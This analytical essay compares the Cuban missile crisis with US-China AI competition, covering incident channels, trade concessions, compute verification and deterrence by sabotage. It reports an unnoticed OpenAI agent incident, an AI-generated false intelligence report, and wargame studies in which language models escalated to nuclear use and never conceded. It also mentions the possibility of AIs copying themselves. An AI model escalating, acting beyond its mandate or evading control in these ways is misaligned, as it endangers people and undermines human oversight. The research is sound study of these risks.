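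The nearest parallel in 1962 is the lost U-2 over Soviet territory, which Khrushchev said his side could have mistaken for a bomber. Chinese state television drew a broader parallel in its programme on the September agreement. It said that the superpowers had nearly started a nuclear war because they lacked an efficient direct line, and then told the story of the 1963 hotline. A son of Robert Kennedy recalled his father's advice to see a crisis from the other country's side. The programme took from 1962 a lesson about communication, which requires no concessions, and did not mention the missiles in Turkey.

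A message through the channel would prove little by itself, since a government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Beijing thinks half of all such intrusions are deliberate. Washington always reports a real accident, but it also claims an accident after 80 per cent of its deliberate attacks. Its message lowers Beijing's estimate only from 50 to 44 per cent. If Washington also hands over computer logs that it could convincingly fake after 10 per cent of attacks, the estimate falls to 9 per cent. Most of the reduction comes from the logs, some of which would be commercially or militarily sensitive.

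In the Australian case, OpenAI did not know for about two months what its agent had done, and no government can warn another of an accident that nobody has noticed. A channel between governments therefore helps only if companies find such incidents quickly and report them to their own governments. The channel would also lose much of its value if either government took up the deniable sabotage that MAIM relies on, because every claim of an accident would then look like a cover story.

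### What could play the part of the Jupiters

Warnings can prevent a war that starts by mistake. They help less when a government correctly understands its rival's project and fears it, because that government may need a concession before it backs down. The Jupiter missiles were an unusually good concession because they were obsolete, so the Americans lost little militarily by giving them up. An open trade would have been politically damaging, but secrecy avoided most of the damage, and the Soviets could still expect to find out whether the missiles had been removed.

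| Candidate | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | Could it be done quietly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | Some of its hold over China's computing power | Something in return, such as freer rare-earth exports | Hardly, except through individual licences |
| Limits on training | Part of its lead | A chance to catch up while the Americans wait | For a short delay, perhaps |
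| Safety information | Test methods and some knowledge of its models' weaknesses | The same | Yes |

Chips are the obvious concession for America to offer because its government controls their export. The main drawback is that, unlike the removal of the Jupiter missiles, supplying more chips would make the rival stronger. It would also be hard to hide. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again, including on Chinese customers who rent computing power in overseas data centres, and any reversal would be news. The best chip that China may buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and Bessent says that Chinese firms have ordered few of them because China is building its own supply. An offer of more H200s might therefore gain America very little. America could more easily hide a private promise not to tighten the rules further, but such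 a promise would also be easier to break.

In return, China could export more rare earths, the metals whose export it restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs. After the September summit, the White House was still working to return shipments to what it called appropriate levels, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety…* (2026). Beijing could approve more exports without announcing a concession, and American buyers would soon know whether the metals had arrived. The officials who could arrange such an exchange already meet, since the first AI dialogue took place inside the trade talks.

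Limits on training would address the danger more directly, and they could have a credible public explanation. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown and Altman also scaled back development at OpenAI. A president could privately promise Beijing that a particular training run would start late, while the company explained the delay as its own caution. This resembles the removal of the Jupiter missiles, which the Americans had already considered. It would work for weeks or months. A longer halt would require many employees and investors to stay silent, and China would have to trust that nobody was training the model elsewhere. Trump has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve the American lead.

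Safety information is the easiest thing to share. Bessent expects the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan, now a fellow at Brookings, suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, though he warns that distrust could hinder this. Such exchanges are worthwhile, but they are too small a concession to end a standoff, because a government that fears permanent defeat will not stand down in return for a better test for dangerous models.

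None of these concessions is as convenient to trade as the fifteen obsolete missiles in Turkey were. A package might come closer. The United States could delay a training run, China could export more rare earths, and both could give the public the same explanation about safety. They would still need a discreet envoy whom both leaders trusted. Bessent has the access, but he is a cabinet secretary who discusses the talks on television, which makes him an odd choice for a back channel.

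### Mutual restraint

The public half of the 1962 settlement was a promise not to attack, and a similar promise about AI would need no secrecy. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND proposes that the United States and China formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects, though he does not mention Cuba. Washington would make this official doctrine and be open about its posture. It would also use new AI capabilities with restraint, so that China had less reason to fear subjugation.

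He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem, so he proposes that the United States also improve its intelligence on AI programmes in China and elsewhere, keep investing so that it never falls far behind, and make its society and data centres harder to damage. He puts most weight on the last, which he calls resilience. In his account, the two sides avoided war with each other during the Cold War because each could retaliate after any attack, so neither could gain by striking first. He thinks MAIM reverses this logic because it depends on a standing threat to strike first. He also doubts that either country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

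The proposal depends on Mazarr's expectation that superintelligence will arrive unevenly and in many small steps, perhaps early in one field and late in another, so that no single moment gives either country total dominance. If he is right, neither government will face a deadline like the one in Cuba. If recursive self-improvement produced a sudden jump, the lagging government would have to keep its promise just when it most wanted to break it. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change his assessment.

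His supporting measures also conflict with one another. He suggests hiding and dispersing parts of the AI infrastructure to protect it, but a rival that cannot see a project may assume the worst about it. The mutual promise would also require a larger sacrifice from China as long as the United States leads, because China is more likely to need the threat it would be giving up. Beijing would probably want something in return, which again raises the issue of concessions on chips or a slower pace.

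### The objection to any bargain

Michaela Dodge and Michael Hochberg would offer China neither private channels nor concessions. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026), they argue that Beijing favors limits on AI because it is behind and intends to cheat. In their view, American courts would enforce an agreement on American companies, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies ignored it. They cite German violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet record on arms control. They think AI is even harder to police because the same model can write both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

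They would have the United States go as fast as it can and deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent. They cite estimates that the advantage from such chokepoints has a half-life of five to ten years, and expect the longer figure only with proper controls. They admit that current enforcement is leaky. (They also disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the part of the article that makes this case.)

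The objection is strong against a long-term cap on training, because a country that obeyed the cap while its rival cheated might never recover its lead. It is much weaker against an incident channel, which limits nobody's AI. Talks can even serve the competitive aims that Dodge and Hochberg care about. Former officials told Chow that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

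A trade like the one in 1962 also needs less trust than a treaty, because each side can deliver in stages and stop if the other does not. The Americans removed the Jupiters only after the Soviet missiles had left Cuba, so Khrushchev took the greater risk. If the chokepoints really are weakening, the US may even have reason to trade some of them while China still wants what they withhold. Dodge and Hochberg would answer that this arms an adversary, and for the most advanced chips they are probably right. But they do not take into account that the better their own policy works, the further China falls behind and the more reason it has to consider sabotage.

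## Where critics say the comparison breaks down

Both lessons drawn from 1962 apply only if a government can see its rival's weapons and the rival's leader can order them removed. Critics doubt that either condition would hold for AI. Most of them write about deterrence or arms control in general, and only a few mention Cuba.

### Seeing the threat

U-2 photographs revealed the missiles in Cuba, but photographs can't show how capable an AI system is. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), which does not mention Cuba, treats the difficulty of observing AI progress as the main weakness of MAIM, a proposed system of deterrence by sabotage. Under MAIM, spies would mostly watch computing power, chips and data centres. But better algorithms, new model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much and are much harder to see. The Chinese company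 DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, cost considerably less to build than leading American models and surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations.

A government might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and wrongly conclude that it is racing to build superintelligence, or it might miss a new model design entirely. More aggressive spying creates another problem, because an agent who can monitor a laboratory can also steal from it.

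False alarms are hard to avoid when the real event is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance that the rival is close to a breakthrough, and that the intelligence service would raise the alarm in 80 per cent of cases where it was close and 10 per cent of cases where it was not. An alarm would be right only about 30 per cent of the time. A second, independent alarm would raise the figure to about 77 per cent. But a frightened government might treat two reports as independent even if both were based on the same chip purchases.

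Some critics say an AI project would be easier to hide than missiles were. The usual reply is that a serious project needs huge data centres, which nobody can hide. AI Frontiers agrees that spies should track them, and Katzke and Futerman expected electricity use and supply chains to reveal a secret project. The photographs of 1962 didn't show everything either, since American analysts missed the tactical warheads.

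Anthropic released figures in December 2026 showing that most of the Claude models it released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing power used to train the models, and he credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic once called 10²⁶ operations a starting point for regulation, but since June it has recommended a threshold one-tenth as high.

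These figures cast doubt on whether outsiders can judge a model by the size of its training run, but less doubt on whether they can find the data centre. The outsiders also erred toward alarm, which is the more dangerous error for a government deciding whether to attack. Spies inside a company might be more accurate than the public estimators.

Laboratories could publish better measures themselves. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) shared Anthropic's "pretraining loss", after OpenAI had shared its own. This number measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. It leaves out the second stage, when models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a rival could still underestimate the finished system.

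Outside analysts could test the objection by estimating the abilities of several unreleased models and comparing their estimates with the laboratories' records. Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its internal data, according to *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. That would make the test possible at one American company, but Washington would learn nothing from it about Chinese laboratories.

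### Counting what leaves

Once Khrushchev gave way, the Americans could count his missiles as they left Cuba. A similar count would not work for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because anyone who has the file can copy it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe AI as "a technology that escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and add that AI systems might copy themselves. A government that deleted a dangerous model could not prove that it had kept no copy, and its researchers would still remember how they had built it.

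But the Soviet Union kept its missiles, and the knowledge of how to build them, when it withdrew them from Cuba in 1962. An AI agreement could likewise limit how each country uses its chips, which are physical and scarce, without restricting knowledge. A stolen or hidden model needs chips to run, and training a better one takes many more.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how companies might prove that they had slowed down. Each company would log every job on its chips, recording the hours used, the type of chip, the user, the model and the data. It would then convert chip use to a common measure, separate research that makes models more capable from everything else, and publish the totals. In their illustration, such research takes 66 per cent of a company's computing power without a slowdown and 20 per cent with one. They concede that the basic scheme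 is too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under pressure to cheat. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

Even a small amount of undetected computing power becomes more serious as algorithms improve. Suppose a company secretly devotes 6 per cent of its computing power to forbidden research, and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. After two years, that hidden share could do work that would have taken 54 per cent of the company's computing power at the start. Inspectors who could verify a six-month halt might therefore be unable to verify one lasting three years.

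Anthropic's figures make this worry more pressing. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called them bad news for most proposed agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. One of these, Plan A, would publish advances in algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every data centre large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less computing power than people thought, smaller, unwatched sites become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic was describing most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more. That correction is fair, and it means inspectors could still look for the largest training runs.

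Verification in 1962 was also imperfect. Castro kept the inspectors out, and the settlement held because the Americans could see enough from outside Cuba. Engineers could test whether inspectors would see enough to verify an AI halt. A company could ask some of its staff to try to hide a training run from the auditors, and the two governments could repeat the exercise at a small data centre before either relied on the method.

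### No crisis, or no time

Some critics think AI will advance too gradually to produce a crisis like the Cuban one, which lasted thirteen days. Rendall and colleagues accept that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states and societies to adapt. They cite sceptics who point out that even the most brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production. Mazarr expects much the same.

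Other critics think leaders would have far less time than in 1962. AI Frontiers cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's description of a fast takeoff, a leap to superintelligence within "minutes, hours, or days". Spies could hardly report such a change in time, and advisers could not spend a week debating it.

These two criticisms can't both count against the comparison, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. They also call for different preparations. If progress is gradual, governments have years to build trust and make their data centres harder to damage, but if a breakthrough takes hours, only agreements and orders already in place will matter. Standing orders to sabotage a rival at the first sign of a breakthrough would be reckless if breakthroughs came slowly and false alarms were common.

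If AI progress is slow for years and then jumps, the crisis would probably come before the jump, when one side expects it. AI Frontiers describes how each government could come to fear that the other believes it is close to superintelligence and will attack, so each would want to attack first.

A gradual change can also cause a sudden crisis. The Soviet Union had been shipping weapons to Cuba for months, but the crisis began for Kennedy when he saw the photographs of the missile sites. An intelligence report about years of steady Chinese or American progress could also start a crisis if it persuaded a president that time was running out. The comparison therefore holds only if leaders believe they face a deadline, whether or not that belief is correct.

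Experts tend to expect a pace between the two extremes. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI experts, who gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Expected dates have since moved much closer. More than half of the respondents also saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI reaching that level. That would be extraordinarily fast, but it would still give governments months or years to react.

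A treaty might spare governments from having to guess how fast AI will advance. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes one that would limit AI only when a serious threat, such as loss of control, came too close. These limits would suit gradual progress if both governments could recognise the threat, but they would come too late in a takeoff lasting hours.

Anthropic's new measurement of how much of its AI research is done by AI could help decide between the critics. If that share approaches 100% and new models improve no faster than before, a takeoff within hours becomes hard to believe. If improvement speeds up sharply as the share rises, the gradual view becomes harder to defend.

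### Who is in charge

Kennedy and Khrushchev commanded most of the forces that could have started a war. In an AI crisis, companies would own many of the important systems, and AI would write some of the reports that leaders relied on. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that today's systems are already dangerous because they can amplify leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information and speed up escalation.

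CNN published an example in September 2026. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes an intelligence report that circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence relating to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable.

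Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

CNN's story is detailed and plausible, but it rests on four anonymous sources, two of whom described the boarding party and the aircraft. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is an opinion about what China would have done. CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. Other reports, including The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeated CNN's account without independently confirming it.

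If the account is accurate, the break with 1962 is smaller than the critics suggest. Leaders did not fully control events then either, as the lost U-2 and the submarine B-59 showed, and in both years someone stopped to check before acting. AI made it easier for one analyst's mistake to pass for finished intelligence. According to CNN, the American military and intelligence agencies have no single standard for verifying AI-generated information.

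Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* considers what AI might have done in 1962. No sensor could prove that there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba, so a system trained on the doctrine of the day might have concluded that the cautious course was to destroy the missiles before they were ready. The essay attributes Kennedy's caution to his combat experience in the Second World War and the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. It concedes that very good AI might also have recommended restraint. It also notes that almost all of Kennedy's advisers favoured air strikes, which weakens the contrast between people and machines. An AI adviser trained on their views would have recommended air strikes too.

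Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how language models behave as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), three models played 21 games totaling 329 turns. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident that only the side responsible knew about.

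| Share of games in which the model… | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Simulated accidents caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars, while Gemini deliberately chose its only one. The models had eight ways to make a concession, from a token gesture to surrender, and never used any of them. When one side made a nuclear threat or took another nuclear step, the other de-escalated only 25 per cent of the time. Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in all of its games with a deadline. Payne cautions that only particular scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

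The experiment cannot show how human leaders would behave, because no people played. The models had no families or cities to lose. Payne's scoring also produced a winner in every game, whereas the 1962 crisis ended in a settlement. The models never made a concession, which made them poor stand-ins for Kennedy and Khrushchev, who both did. They also played leaders, which is a different task from advising them.

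Other tests suggest that the results depend heavily on the set-up. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a simulated border dispute in which AI players avoided war until the designers told one side to resolve the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran only a few games of each kind and do not know which of their design choices mattered. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models multiple-choice questions about nuclear crises, and the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers. When the researchers asked the same question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time, so a president who consulted such a model twice might get two different recommendations.

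There is still no experiment in which experienced officials play the same crisis many times, some with AI advisers and some without, so that researchers can compare how often each group escalates.

### A shared fear

In 1962 both leaders feared nuclear war, and the world had seen what nuclear weapons did to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A reader commenting on Geopolitechs calls the comparison between AI and the missile crisis "a bit exaggerated" because AI has caused no comparable disaster. The point is sound, though one reader's comment has little authority. With AI, many leaders mainly fear coming second. Trump said in July 2026 that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026) criticises this remark as zero-sum in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*.

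In the Asia Times opinion article *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, Yang (2026) explicitly objects to the 1962 comparison and thinks people are judging the September summit by the wrong model, the hotline that followed the missile crisis. A few states own the world's nuclear weapons, keep them in known places and control them through chains of command, whereas most AI risk has no such owner or location. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers access many models, Chinese models grew from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, and American companies use them too. Yang would have preferred an early-warning system to the new incident channel, which for now seems to be little more than an open line between Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng.

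If AI risk is like a pathogen, each government wants early warning of a problem, even one that began in a rival's territory, because a disease can spread to everyone, whereas a missile threatens the country it is aimed at. This comparison fits a dangerous flaw in a model used worldwide. It fits less well when a government fears that its rival's AI will work exactly as intended. Superintelligence, unlike an epidemic, might give one country a decisive lead, and a warning about a flaw could reveal how advanced the sender's research was.

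Rendall and colleagues reply that a superintelligence that escaped human control would be a catastrophe for both countries, even if their leaders worry more about losing the race. Fear wasn't universal in 1962 either, as Castro and LeMay showed, but it was enough that Kennedy and Khrushchev were afraid.

Chinese scholars disagree about how much common ground is needed. Xiao, in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, regards AI safety as one of the few subjects on which the two countries can still cooperate. Another essay by a Tsinghua University scholar, which the Philippine Daily Inquirer carried, calls a unified framework for AI risk "neither achievable nor necessary" and recommends managing the differences. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, recalls that the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons looked easy to agree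 on but took effort, and says that no agreement with the Chinese government is easy.

Governments can express concern while giving up little, so their statements are weak evidence of a shared fear. It would be stronger evidence if one government delayed a valuable model of its own because the other had warned it of a danger.
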